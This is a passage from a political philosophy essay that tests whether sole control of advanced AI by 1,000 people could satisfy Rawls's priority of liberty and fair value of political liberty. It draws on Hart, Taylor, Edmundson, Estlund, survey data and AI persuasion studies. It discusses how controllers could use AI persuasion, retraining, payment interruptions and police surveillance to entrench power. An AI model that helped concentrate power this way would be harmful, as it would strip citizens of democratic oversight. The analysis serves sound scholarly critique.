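Maximin requires the parties to avoid the worse of these two positions, but they cannot use it to decide which is worse. Nor can they compare how unhappy Nora and Sam are, because Rawls compares people by primary goods, not satisfaction. Nora has more income than Sam but less liberty, and both are primary goods. To rank the two positions, the parties need to know how much weight to give liberty relative to income, which the argument was supposed to establish.

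Hart saw that religion might be different. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he allows that any rational person who understood religious faith might agree that a believer whom the law forbids to worship is worse off than a fairly poor man who misses a large gain because he may not sell a religious freedom that means little to him. It is less obvious that everyone would agree about Nora and Sam. Hart suspected that Rawls had quietly given the parties his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who would never exchange political activity for comfort.

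Rawls agreed that the parties may not hold such an ideal. He replied that his conception of citizens as free and equal enters the theory through the limits on the parties' reasoning and through the list of primary goods. This explains where the premise comes from, but it will not persuade someone who rejects it, as Rawls more or less admitted. If a critic insists that every human interest has a rate of exchange with every other, he wrote, "we have reached an impasse". He could then only show that his principles as a whole are workable and fit the deepest convictions of a democratic society.

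The AI case gives better reasons to side with Nora than Hart's general comparison does. Hart placed his poor man just above the threshold, while Sam is well past it. Sam can also campaign for a government that would license the controllers to run the AI. That arrangement, sole control with elections, pays $60,000 too. Without elections, Nora has no legal way to get her vote back. Sam may also change his mind, since a man who ignores politics at 25 may want a say at 45, when a new law affects his children. But these reasons show only that the vote is very valuable, and Hart could accept them all without agreeing that it is beyond price.

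### Barry's charge and Taylor's repair

The political philosopher Brian Barry called the priority of liberty "outlandishly extreme" (quoted in Taylor 2014, *The Priority of Liberty*). Read strictly, the rule forbids even a tiny restriction of a basic liberty for the sake of an enormous gain in wealth. But Taylor's examples show that the rule is sometimes attractive. Suppose preachers persuade so many people to give up material things that the economy shrinks and less remains for the poor. Fining the preachers would help the worst off, but Rawls's rule forbids it. Many people who find the rule extreme would probably agree with Rawls here. They might hesitate to agree with him about a small fine for denying the Holocaust if the fine made the country much more stable.

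Taylor's more precise criticism is that Rawls often infers that the liberties have lexical priority from the fact that they serve some very important interest. Taylor calls this the inference fallacy. The conclusion follows only if the interest itself outranks everything that money can buy and nothing else could protect it as well as the liberties do. Rawls's argument from self-respect meets neither condition, because he never shows that self-respect outranks all other goods, and a minor restriction that applies equally to everyone need not humiliate anyone. Taylor finds the same gap in the argument from stability, since fines for advocating violent revolution might make a society more stable.

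Taylor thinks that one of Rawls's arguments, the one from the hierarchy of interests, can avoid the fallacy if Kant's idea of autonomy supports it. Autonomy in this sense is the ability to step back from one's desires and circumstances and decide how to live. The repaired argument has four steps:

1. Forming, revising and pursuing a plan of life is part of being autonomous.
2. To give up this ability in return for satisfying more desires is to live by impulse, as other animals do, so a free person may not trade it for anything less important.
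3. Some liberties are indispensable to it. For instance, people cannot make an informed choice about a way of life if the law forbids them to discuss it.
4. Those liberties therefore have the same priority as the ability they protect.

The third step works well for freedom of thought, conscience and speech, but only up to a point for protection against arbitrary arrest, as Taylor admits in the later paper. If the state accepted a slightly higher risk of wrongful arrest and spent the savings on better media, people might be just as able to plan their lives.

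The vote is even harder to defend, because people can form and revise their plans without it. Taylor offers a counterexample to the reply that they need the vote to protect the liberties they use to plan. In it, the state randomly picks 10% of the population before each election, and only they may vote. Because the sample has roughly the same interests as the whole population, politicians have no new reason to abuse the other 90%, who are spared the time and trouble of voting. If the vote matters only as protection, Rawls has no grounds to object to this lottery. In 2003 Taylor had already called this gap in Rawls's argument "a notable and perhaps troubling failure".

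The 2014 paper tries to close this gap by suggesting that voting and holding office might be how citizens exercise their sense of justice, by helping to make fair laws for everyone. The lottery would then wrong the 90% even if their other liberties were safe. But people also exercise a sense of justice on juries, in unions and at home, so it is doubtful that they need the vote to do so. The proposal would also change Rawls's theory. He gives the political liberties and freedom of conscience equal weight, but because he ranks the sense of justice above the pursuit of one's own good, the proposal would make the political liberties outrank freedom of conscience.

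Another problem with the repair is that utilitarians, who care about satisfying desires, have no reason to refuse to trade autonomy for other goods. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for principles that people with very different philosophies could all accept, and Taylor concludes that the priority of liberty cannot be one of them. Utilitarians might still support a constitution that never allows violations of the basic liberties if they expected legislatures to erode those liberties otherwise.

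### How much of the rule survives

Nobody in this debate has proved that the vote outranks every possible sum of money. Hart showed that maximin does not establish this, and Taylor's repair does not clearly establish it either. But a much weaker premise is enough to reject sole control without elections.

Under Taylor's lottery, tens of millions of people can remove the government at the next election, but under sole control without elections, nobody outside the controlling group can. The controllers also decide what the AI systems learn to do and how the police may use them. Taylor allows a society to replace the vote with another protection that works equally well. The controllers could promise to train the systems to refuse any order to censor or arrest critics, but they could later retrain them, so this protection would depend on the people it is supposed to restrain. The vote therefore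 seems necessary in this case to protect speech, conscience and the rule of law. If Taylor's repaired argument gives speech and conscience priority over wealth, it gives the vote the same priority.

The self-respect argument is also stronger here than in Taylor's examples, which involve small restrictions that apply to everyone. Taking the vote from all but 1,000 people is a large and unequal restriction, and Taylor agrees with Rawls that citizens of a just society would never consent to unequal basic liberties.

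Even someone willing to trade the right to vote for money should reject sole control without elections. Both versions of sole control pay $60,000, so ending elections raises no one's payment. The version with elections would remain feasible even if the controllers refused to run the AI unless they also ruled the country. Barry's objection therefore has little force here, because it concerns cases where a small loss of liberty would bring a large gain. Sole control with elections preserves the right to vote, although that vote may not keep its fair value.

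### Survey evidence on trading elections for income

Survey experiments give a rough idea of how many people are more like Nora and how many more like Sam. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in the fall and winter of 2021–2022. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied randomly in six respects: the respondent's own income, the average income, whether free elections chose the government, whether there was public health insurance, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and how unequal incomes were.

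Free elections mattered most, raising the chance that respondents chose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States. The researchers then calculated how much extra income would make up for the loss of free elections by dividing the effect of elections on the ratings by the effect of personal income.

| | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
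| Extra income needed, as a share of the country's average income | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| The same amount per month, adjusted for prices | $2,141 | $9,714 | $13,165 |

The controllers' offer falls well short of this. Moving from $40,000 to $60,000 raises income by 50%. At the American rate of 219%, people on $40,000 would want a total of about $128,000. In dollar terms rather than percentages, the American price is about $158,000 extra a year. Even the Brazilian price, about $25,700 a year, is more than the $20,000 on offer.

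These prices are extrapolations. The incomes in the survey ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody considered an offer to triple their income. The calculation also assumes that every extra dollar matters equally. If later dollars matter less, the true prices are higher. On the other hand, respondents were turning down hypothetical money, and poor people might answer differently if it were real.

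Adserà and colleagues estimated that about 75% of respondents would choose a society with elections over an otherwise identical one without them. About a fifth leaned the other way, most of them weakly. The researchers also estimated what it would take for a majority to prefer the society without elections. If money were the only other difference, both personal and average income would have to be about 400% higher there in Brazil and France, and about 500% higher in the United States. At the American figure, the controllers would have to pay $240,000 if shared control paid $40,000. Services could be a cheaper way to win people over. At equal incomes, a slight majority of French respondents chose the society without elections if it alone had public health insurance and rewarded effort.

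The questions described elections as either present or absent. Adserà and colleagues discuss other experiments in which voters were fairly tolerant of candidates who broke democratic rules in smaller ways. Controllers who weakened elections gradually might therefore meet less resistance than those who openly offered to pay people to give them up.

Some respondents would give up elections for three times their income. They are putting a finite price on elections, which Rawls's lexical ranking does not allow, so the results do not vindicate him. The results also do not answer Hart, who asked how bad the worst position is, not how many people would be in it. The respondents also knew their own politics and convictions, which the veil of ignorance would have hidden.

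A higher offer that a majority accepted would not settle the question either. Rawls holds that a majority's preference, "however strong and enduring", is no reason to deny anyone a basic liberty. Someone who rejects his theory still has to consider the people who refuse the offer. If 60% of the 340 million residents accepted $240,000 a year and the controllers then ended elections, the other 136 million would lose their political liberties in a sale they had opposed.

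## Testing whether political liberty keeps its fair value

Under sole control with elections, the controller has one vote, like everyone else, so the political liberties are formally equal. Rawls also requires these liberties to keep their fair value, so the next test is whether a resident living on $60,000 has roughly the same chance to influence politics as a controller living on $1 billion.

### A liberty and its worth

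In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes a liberty from its worth. People have a liberty when the law permits them to do something and forbids others to stop them. Its worth is how much use they can make of it, which depends on their money, education and authority. For example, everyone may publish a newspaper, but few can afford to. Rawls says that poverty lowers the worth of this liberty but does not take the liberty away.

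Rawls accepts that most liberties will be worth more to the rich. He argues that under the difference principle the poor at least have more means of using their liberties than they would under any other arrangement. By this reasoning sole control does well, since $60,000 pays for more books, more travel and better legal advice than $40,000 does.

The philosopher Norman Daniels attacked this reasoning in a 1975 essay, *Equal Liberty and Unequal Worth of Liberty*. Socialists had long complained that equal rights are merely formal if the wealthy can steer legislation, and Daniels turned this complaint against Rawls's argument. He argued that if the parties in the original position have good reasons to want equal liberties, they have the same reasons to want to be equally able to use them, so a theory that allows large inequalities of wealth undermines its own first principle.

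Rawls credited Daniels with raising the problem and answered it with the guarantee of fair value, which covers only the political liberties. Whether the guarantee is met depends on a comparison between citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated, and no one is obliged to take part in politics. Edmundson, in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, reads the guarantee as partly hypothetical, because people who ignore politics must be able to have about as much influence as others if they change their minds. He adds that a society can't pass the test by leaving its poor without the skills or motivation for politics and then giving fair treatment only to the few who have them.

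The political liberties get this protection because politics has what Rawls calls "limited space". A district elects one representative and a legislature can debate only so many bills, so people with more money can combine to fill that space and shut others out. The worth of a political liberty therefore depends on how much a person has compared with others. Freedom of religion is different, because one believer's pilgrimage does not limit another's. Moving from shared to sole control raises a poor resident's income by half but raises the income of the richest 1,000 a hundredfold. The resident can then make more use of freedom of religion but less use of the right to stand for office.

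Rawls's second reason for protecting the fair value of political liberty is that politics produces the laws that shape the rest of society, including who will be rich later. He does not claim that political activity is the best way to live, and he expects most citizens to care more about other things.

Rawls refuses to extend the guarantee of fair value to every liberty. If the wider guarantee meant sharing all goods equally, society would lose the benefits of efficient organization. If it meant giving everyone a fixed bundle of goods, it would add nothing to the difference principle. If it meant funding people according to what their beliefs require, those who felt obliged to build cathedrals would receive more than those who prayed at home, and he thought this could lead to civil strife.

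The guarantee of fair value matters because the difference principle sets no limit on the gap between rich and poor. Rawls admits that "we cannot be sure" the inequalities it permits will be small enough to stop the rich from crowding others out of politics. Edmundson points out that Rawls relied on fair value to answer critics who objected to the missing limit. The controllers' incomes may therefore be unjust under the fair-value test even if the worst off gain from them.

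Krishnamurthy (2012), in *Reconceiving Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, argues that people who help to make a decision come to see it as partly their own and are more willing to abide by it. She imagines a society in which the poor can vote but the rich sway legislation through campaign contributions. The poor would feel some ownership of the laws, but less than they would if public money paid for campaigns. Her argument explains why paying residents $60,000 a year is a poor substitute for political influence, since the payment gives them a reason to like the result without giving them a part in producing it. Krishnamurthy bases the argument on how free and equal citizens should see themselves, not on surveys, so it can't be used to estimate how much inequality of influence people would tolerate.

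### What the controllers could spend

Suppose the richest 1,000 people under each arrangement spend 1% of their income on politics. For scale, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, projected that the 2024 US federal elections would cost at least $15.9 billion. A federal election cycle lasts two years, so the last row counts two years of spending.

| | Sole control | Shared control | Open release |
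|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly political spending by each of the richest 1,000 | $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly total for all 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| The same total per resident | $29 | 29 cents | 15 cents |
| Two-year total as a share of the cost of the 2024 federal elections | 126% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

With 1% of their income, the controllers could outspend all the candidates, parties and outside groups of 2024 combined. Under shared control, 1% of the income of the richest 1,000 people would be about what a modest interest group spends.

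A defender could reply that the residents have far more money in total. If each of them also gave 1%, or $600, they would raise $204 billion a year, about 20 times as much as the controllers. But a thousand people can agree on a plan much more easily than 340 million can. A resident who gives $600 to oppose the controllers bears the whole cost and hardly affects the outcome, whereas it makes financial sense for a controller to spend $10 million to keep an income of $1 billion. The guarantee also concerns each citizen's chance of influence, and a controller can spend more than 16,000 times as much as a resident by giving up the same share of income.

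The hundredth campaign advertisement persuades fewer people than the first, so money does not turn into votes at a fixed rate. Money may have a larger effect before the campaign starts, because candidates need funds to run and donors can decline to support anyone who wants to revoke the license. Rawls called universal suffrage "an insufficient counterpoise" to private money because, when private donors pay for parties and elections, the measures that would correct the imbalance are seldom properly presented to the public.

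By the end of February 2026, AI companies and their backers had committed or planned to spend at least $185 million on the 2026 US elections, with most of the campaign still ahead. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors light regulation of AI. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. The same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The combined $185 million is close to the $200 million that the richest 1,000 would spend over two years under shared control, and about a hundredth of what the controllers would spend under sole control.

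In 2026, a candidate who wanted stricter AI rules could hope for help from a group that Anthropic funded, even if other AI money went to the opponent. If one group had sole control of advanced AI, a candidate who proposed to end that control could expect no money from a rival AI company.

### Persuasion and information

The controllers could also use the AI systems themselves to influence voters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Under sole control, the controllers decide which campaigns may use such a system. They could reserve the best one for candidates they like and leave other candidates to rely on human volunteers, at about the disadvantage the study measured.

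Covert persuasion seems weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. This gives little support to the common fear that a slanted assistant will slowly change a whole population's views, at least over two months and on one issue. One point could still reverse an election that stood at 50.4% to 49.6% if votes shifted as opinions did, which the experiment did not test.

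Open persuasion is the greater danger, but it is also easier to answer. Voters know that someone is trying to convince them, and an opponent with an equally good system can argue back. It becomes unfair if one side lacks such a system. Campaigns already rely on AI for much of their work. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports that this spending, for the midterms, was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The figure measures how campaigns used AI, not what AI companies gave them. A party that makes its advertisements, speeches and voter lists with one supplier's systems would struggle to campaign if that supplier cut it off shortly before the election.

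Even an assistant that never argues for anyone influences what residents learn about politics, because it has to choose which of twelve candidates to mention first, which scandal to include in a summary and whether to treat a proposal to revoke the license as serious. Rawls holds that citizens need the means to inform themselves about political issues and a fair chance to put their own proposals on the agenda. If most residents follow the news through one system, its designers have unusual power over both.

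In *Digital Domination*, Matthew David Hamilton makes a similar argument about social media. He writes that recommendation algorithms give technology executives influence over elections without making them answerable to voters. States struggle to hold the companies to account because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can respond. Hamilton's cases are advertising and social media, which compete for attention with newspapers, television and one another. A single controller of the most capable AI would face less competition. Failing the fair-value test also takes less proof than Hamilton's republican theory requires, because a large inequality in the chance to influence decisions is enough, even without domination.

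The controllers' best answer is that their systems could make politics more equal. A resident who cannot afford a lawyer or a policy adviser could ask the AI to explain a tax bill, find its effect on one household and draft a letter to a legislator. Such help has always gone mainly to the rich. Hamilton discusses a comparable claim by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that rule by algorithm could reduce arbitrary power because it removes the moods and biases of officials. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to approve loans, citizens must have equal influence over the people who run it, or the algorithm may simply carry out its makers' wishes. An AI that gives free political advice would have to meet the same condition, and under sole control nobody outside the controlling group can alter the AI.

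Rawls's guarantee of the fair value of political liberty may be too narrow to deal with concentrated control of AI. Davenport (1996), in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties*, objects that it demands comparatively little reform of civil society, and prefers Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a public sphere in which citizens reason together. Rawls's scheme allows freedom of speech and association to be worth more to some people than to others, although people form many of their political opinions in conversations, clubs and entertainment that no election law covers. An AI system used for homework, companionship and work would be part of all three. Rawls's test, when applied to AI, should therefore cover every channel that substantially affects political influence, even if its main purpose is not political.

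### A government that depends on the controllers

The legislature could revoke the license, but doing so would be costly. If the controllers stopped the payments for one month, every resident would lose $5,000, and the worst off would have no other income. The controllers could apply pressure without threatening anyone, by announcing a month of maintenance shortly after a committee scheduled hearings on the license.

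Residents may also vote for the controllers simply because they want to keep $60,000 a year. People who vote for a higher income are using their political liberties, so this alone does not violate fair value. The unfairness comes from the controllers' ability to interrupt that income whenever they wish, because no other citizen has a comparable way to influence a vote.

Government offices face a similar difficulty. Suppose the legislature's budget staff ask the AI what would happen if a public agency took over the systems, and it predicts that payments would fall to $25,000. The true figure might be $40,000, but the staff would need independent experts and an equally capable system to find the mistake. Officials might drop the idea even though no controller had spoken to them.

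Governments have always depended on private producers, and legislatures still regulate banks and electric companies. But a government can usually turn to another bank, or put its own managers into a power station that engineers already understand. It is in a much weaker position when one group has the only working version of something and the knowledge to run it. The legislature would depend less on that group if it kept a trained public staff, copies of the models and a reserve to cover the payments. A six-month reserve would require $10.2 trillion, or $30,000 per resident.

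### Sealing politics off from wealth

Rawls proposed public funding of campaigns and limits on private contributions. He thought such rules were compatible with free speech if they did not restrict what people say, placed no undue burden on any political group, and were a reasonable way to achieve fair value. A legislature need not find the least restrictive rule, but it should abandon a rule once it knows of an equally effective one that restricts much less.

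A cap on each campaign's automated conversations with voters would probably meet these conditions. A ban on all AI canvassing is harder to judge, because it might hurt poor groups that cannot pay human canvassers. Rawls had the same worry about rules that close public places to political speech, since people without money for other methods rely on those places.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and called the aim of equalizing voices "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Rawls found the decision "profoundly dismaying". He thought it risked treating fair representation as representation in proportion to the influence people manage to exert. He conceded that the limits might not have worked but considered them a permissible attempt.

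Edmundson doubts that campaign rules can hold. Rawls himself describes a cycle, which Edmundson calls the "fact of domination", in which wealth brings political influence, which brings more wealth and then more influence, while poorer citizens who expect to lose stop trying. The people the rules are meant to restrain can use the influence they already have to weaken the rules or install judges who will strike them down. Edmundson cites the line of American decisions that began with *Buckley* as an extreme example. Controllers of advanced AI who paid for every household's income would have more influence over such rules than any donor in that history.

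### Spreading capital widely

A property-owning democracy, a term Rawls took from the economist James Meade, tackles the inequality of wealth itself. Measures such as good public education and inheritance taxes keep skills and capital widely spread, so that no small class controls the economy. Under welfare-state capitalism, a small class may own most productive assets while the state supports those who lose out. Edmundson recounts that Rawls came to reject welfare-state capitalism mainly because it does not even try to guarantee the fair value of the political liberties. Sole control with elections closely resembles welfare-state capitalism with an unusually generous minimum income.

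Spreading the controllers' income would largely solve the problem of campaign money. If each controller kept $10 million a year and the other residents split the rest equally, each of those residents would receive about $2,900 more a year. If the controllers spent 1% of their income on politics, their annual political spending would fall from $10 billion to $100 million.

The other forms of influence would remain, because spreading income or shares doesn't necessarily spread control. Even if residents received voting shares, they might sell them and lose their votes. To counter a single controller, a property-owning democracy would have to spread voting power over the AI systems and stop anyone from buying it up, or split the systems among several independent companies. Having several companies would also give campaigns and government offices other suppliers to choose from.

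### Public ownership of key assets

Edmundson goes further and argues that fair value requires public ownership of the economy's most important productive assets, which Lenin called the "commanding heights." Small businesses could stay private. Rawls thought a society could choose between property-owning democracy and democratic, market-based socialism in light of its history and traditions. Edmundson replies that the choice belongs in the constitution. The framers of a constitution would know how wealth turns into political power and that past democracies had failed to prevent it, so they would not let a legislature that the owners might already dominate decide who owns major assets.

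He also argues, on practical grounds, that citizens can check whether the public owns the major productive assets, while nobody can easily measure whether one person has too much political influence. Public ownership does not require equal incomes, because the right to control an asset is separate from the right to the income it produces. The public could pay talented engineers well to work on a publicly owned AI system without giving them the final say over how anyone uses it.

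Frontier AI systems that finance the whole country would belong to the commanding heights. Yet public ownership would not guarantee fair value, because a ministry could control the systems alone as easily as a company could. The governing party could use the best persuasion system, deny it to the opposition and time the payments to suit elections. Rawls saw this danger and wrote that parties under democratic socialism must be independent of government control and bureaucratic power. Edmundson cites the worry that keeping private capital equally spread would take a bureaucracy large enough to threaten fair value, and his own proposal faces a similar objection.

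Shared control has this weakness too. An elected legislature sets the rules, but the majority that wins one election could use the AI to win the next. Shared control would therefore need an independent body to run the systems, equal access for opposition parties and a ban on using public AI for the government's own campaigns. Its advantage is that the legislature could set these rules under the power it already has over training and access.

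### Whether campaign rules could be enough

Martin O'Neill, whose view Edmundson reports and rejects, argues that several kinds of economy could plausibly secure fair value. The running example gives his view some support. Matching the controllers' $10 billion of political spending with public money would cost each resident $29 a year, or about 0.05% of the $60,000 payment. Even if the controllers spent their entire income of $1 trillion on politics, matching it would cost about $2,940 per resident and leave the worst off with over $57,000, far more than they would have under shared control. A spending limit would be cheaper still. With a limit of $1,000 per person, the controllers could spend only $1 million a year between them.

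The persuasion experiments also support this case. If slanted assistants have little effect and opponents can answer open persuasion, a fair contest may need only limits on money, labels on political messages and equal airtime. Rawls asks only for a roughly equal chance of influence. Campaign rules would also avoid interfering with the economy, which appeals to anyone who thinks the controllers produce more than a public agency would.

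This argument is a good one where a country has several AI suppliers. Under sole control, the controllers' opponents must get the AI they need to compete from the people they oppose. Equal airtime does not help a party much if only the other side has the best AI to plan its campaign, write its messages and talk to voters. Public funding does not help the party buy a system that the controllers refuse to sell, and campaign rules do not stop the controllers from interrupting payments of that funding.

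A defender could add rules to close these gaps. The controllers would have to sell every party the same systems on the same terms, let outside inspectors test the systems for political bias, and pay residents through a public fund with a reserve. For these rules to work, someone else would need the power to correct the systems and overrule the controllers on access, so control would be partly shared. The $60,000 payment might well continue, since nothing in the example makes it depend on the controllers' freedom to favor a party.

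## Testing whether people would accept less political power

Sole control with elections gives 1,000 people far more political influence than anyone else, which seems to violate fair value. But defenders of concentrated control could appeal to an exception in section 37 of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls allows a society to give some citizens less political liberty than others if those with less would accept it "in return for the greater protection of their other liberties". Controllers could argue that residents should leave AI to them because experts would better protect freedom of speech, conscience and the person.

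### Mill's extra votes and the ship's captain

Rawls takes his example from the British philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill expected that a wide suffrage would make manual laborers the great majority of voters. He feared "too low a standard of political intelligence" and class legislation, meaning laws that favor one class at the expense of the rest. He proposed giving most adults one vote and the better educated more than one. The educated would have enough extra votes to block class legislation by the uneducated, but not enough to pass their own.

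Rawls uses this plan to show what form an argument for unequal votes must take, without endorsing or criticizing it. Mill claims that everyone gains, including the people whose votes count for less, and Rawls adds that their gain must consist first of all in greater security for their other liberties. Rawls compares the state to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because they believe that the captain knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. He writes that "plural voting may be perfectly just" to the extent that a government is like this.

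The controllers would need many more votes than Mill proposed giving the educated. If all 340 million residents could vote and each controller had 100 votes, the extra votes would make up about 0.03% of the total and would decide only very close elections. Each controller would need about 340,000 votes for the group to outvote everyone else. Under sole control, the controllers can in effect outvote everyone else on every decision about AI except whether to revoke their license. Rawls holds that the further a system departs from one person, one vote, the stronger the reasons for it must be.

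Mill also thought that nearly everyone must have some say. Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?*, explains this by distinguishing two purposes of voting in Mill's theory. Voters tell the government what their interests are, which takes no expertise, and they help to choose good policies, which does. Expertise can justify extra votes for the second purpose, but denying people any vote would silence them on their own interests, which Mill called a "personal injustice". His argument therefore does not support sole control without elections. But it is not a reliable guide to who should vote, because Mill would have excluded people who could not support themselves. On a strict reading, that includes the worst off in the running example, who live entirely on the controllers' payment.

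### Four conditions for unequal power

Rawls's discussion yields a test with four conditions:

- The gain must be in basic liberties. The extra $20,000 a year that sole control pays does not count.
- The gain must go to the people who have less power. An arrangement that makes only the controllers' own liberties more secure fails.
- The reason for the inequality must be competence, not wealth. Mill agreed that property was no ground for extra votes, except perhaps as a temporary measure.
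- The acceptance must be reasonable. Rawls asks what a representative citizen with less power would accept when designing a constitution, which may differ from what people have in fact agreed to.

The test applies only to unequal political liberty. A bill of rights also limits what voters can decide, but it limits all of them equally, and Rawls finds such restrictions easier to justify. The controllers' license is unequal because someone still has to decide what the AI systems do, and the license transfers that decision from 340 million people to 1,000. Controllers might say that the license limits everyone equally by taking AI off the legislature's agenda, as a constitution does with religion, but a constitution that protects religious freedom doesn't let anyone decide what the country believes.

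### How much room the theory leaves

Estlund argues in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* that section 37 follows from the structure of Rawls's whole theory, though some readers treat it as a slip. Rawls starts from equality in income and opportunity and permits inequalities that benefit those who have less, and he treats votes the same way. He also regards majority rule mainly as a means to just laws, so it makes sense to distribute political power in whatever way best protects the other liberties. Estlund finds the exception for unequal votes in Rawls's account of what full justice permits, so it is not limited to emergencies or societies that are already unjust.

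Estlund argues that unequal votes are compatible with the guarantee of fair value, which keeps wealth and social position from deciding political influence but does not require everyone to have the same number of votes. If a poor teacher had two votes because of her education and a rich merchant had one, public funding of campaigns could still protect both from the influence of money. The philosopher Steven Wall agrees that *A Theory of Justice* permits plural voting, but thinks that unequal votes would themselves destroy fair value.

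Rawls's later work gives less support to the exception. In his 1981 lecture, Rawls holds that the worth of the political liberties must be "approximately equal, or at least sufficiently equal" for all citizens. He also holds that the political process should mirror the original position, in which everyone has equal representation. Estlund thinks this comparison is mistaken for two reasons. Whatever the parties in the original position agree on is just because they agreed on it in fair conditions, but voters can be wrong about justice. Voters should also consider everyone, while the parties look after their own side.

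This is a good objection to the comparison, but the lecture contains another difficulty for Estlund. Rawls writes in it that the basic liberties are the same for each citizen, so "the question of how to compensate for a lesser liberty does not arise". This seems to rule out what he allows in section 37 of the book, where better protection for other liberties can compensate for a lesser one. He kept that passage in the 1999 edition.

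Even if Estlund were right about the exception, controllers could not rely on it. Suppose 20,000 engineers outside the controlling group understand AI as well as the controllers do. Mill's scheme would give both groups extra votes, but under sole control the engineers have no say over the AI's training or use. The controllers differ from them in possessing the AI, which is a form of social power, not competence. Fair value forbids this kind of inequality on both Estlund's and Wall's readings.

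The exception still deserves serious consideration because, as Estlund points out, anyone who insists on equal votes in all circumstances ranks the equal vote above freedom of conscience and speech, even where unequal votes would protect those freedoms better. In a milder case Estlund describes, a country that extended the vote to everyone over ten might reasonably give children's votes less weight than adults'.

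### Whether unequal power is an insult

A second objection to the exception is based on self-respect. Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, argues that citizens see themselves as equals because they can all reason about justice and about how to live. If a society could easily give them an equal say and chooses not to, it treats some people's judgment as worth less than others'. Its laws are also likely to neglect the interests of people with less say, for example by putting most of the garbage dumps where they live. Giving judges and presidents more power doesn't insult other citizens, because those offices require particular skills and everyone has a fair chance to compete for them.

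Krishnamurthy accepts that section 37 allows plural voting in principle, but she doubts that any real scheme could pass its test. People understand their own interests better than other people's and tend to mistake their own interests for the common good. A degree from Oxford or Cambridge doesn't prevent this, so the educated would probably neglect the uneducated even if they meant well.

Wall is not convinced that self-respect requires equal political power. Queralt and González-Ricoy report in *The ballot and the wallet* that he suggests equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth might be enough. He adds that unequal influence insults people only where they share the belief that political power is a mark of status. If residents came to see AI policy as a technical job, like plumbing, they might not mind leaving it to others.

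Queralt and González-Ricoy answer that unequal power does harm whatever people believe about status. Citizens with equal influence have a reason to explain themselves because they have to persuade one another, and anyone who can get their way without persuasion loses that reason. Political power is also harder to escape than an employer's power, covers far more of life and is enforced by the police. The controllers might still explain their decisions out of decency, but residents could not force them to do so.

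Estlund argues that feeling insulted by an arrangement does not by itself show that it is unjust. For example, some white Americans feel threatened by the growing non-white share of the population, but this is no argument against the policies behind that growth. The insult counts only if people can reasonably take the arrangement to deny their equal status. Giving more competent people extra votes need not deny it, because doing so doesn't imply that anyone's interests matter less. Estlund adds, developing a remark of Wall's, that leaving people's other liberties in danger to keep votes equal could also damage their self-respect.

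Estlund's reply works for a modest version of Mill's scheme. If giving teachers a few extra votes really did protect everyone else from wrongful arrest, it would be odd for the others to feel degraded. The reply works much less well for sole control, because Krishnamurthy's argument applies wherever a more equal arrangement is feasible, and shared control is feasible in the running example. Residents could reasonably ask why the country had not chosen an arrangement that gave them a say.

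### The claim that the controllers know more

People often defer to experts without losing anything. In a blog post, *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes*, Krishnamurthy imagines that her husband is a nutritionist and that she usually follows his advice about dinner. She can ask for his reasons and still say no. If she signed a contract that made his decisions binding, she could no longer refuse. Plural voting resembles the contract, because the educated can impose their choice on everyone else whenever they agree among themselves.

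One reader of the post objected that people let expert panels decide which drugs to license without seeming to lack self-respect. Krishnamurthy replied that political decisions affect far more of a person's life, though she conceded that voting for the common good may take skill too. The example suggests a way to divide decisions about AI. Choosing how to test a model for hidden faults is much like licensing a drug. Deciding whether the police may use the model to watch a demonstration is different because experts and other citizens can agree on how well it works but disagree on whether the police should have it.

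Another problem with the ship analogy is that a captain who runs into rocks risks drowning with the passengers, while a faulty police system could lead to the arrest of thousands of residents without putting any controller at risk. Passengers also choose a ship because of where it is going, but the controllers choose the destination as well as the route when they decide what the systems should aim at.

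To establish this claim, the controllers would have to show that they know more about the particular decisions they want to make, and that advising an elected body would not be enough. They would also need a fair test of competence, written and graded by others, and would have to share power with outsiders who passed it. Estlund is unsure whether any such test could satisfy all reasonable people. For example, education has long been correlated with race and class, so people can reasonably suspect that a test based on it favors the views of certain groups.

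A serious test of competence might also select people other than technical experts. Estlund suggests that in an unjust society, competence could be a reason to give extra votes to groups whose liberties are in constant danger. Someone a program has wrongly flagged for fraud may know little about machine learning but a lot about what happens when she tries to appeal.

### The claim that they protect rights better

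This claim fits section 37 best because the benefit claimed for residents is greater liberty. Majorities have often persecuted minorities, and controllers might train AI systems to refuse officials who ask for help with censorship or unlawful arrests. Rawls also reports a classical liberal view that, if people had to choose, a good ruler who respected conscience, personal freedom and the rule of law would be better than political liberties without those protections.

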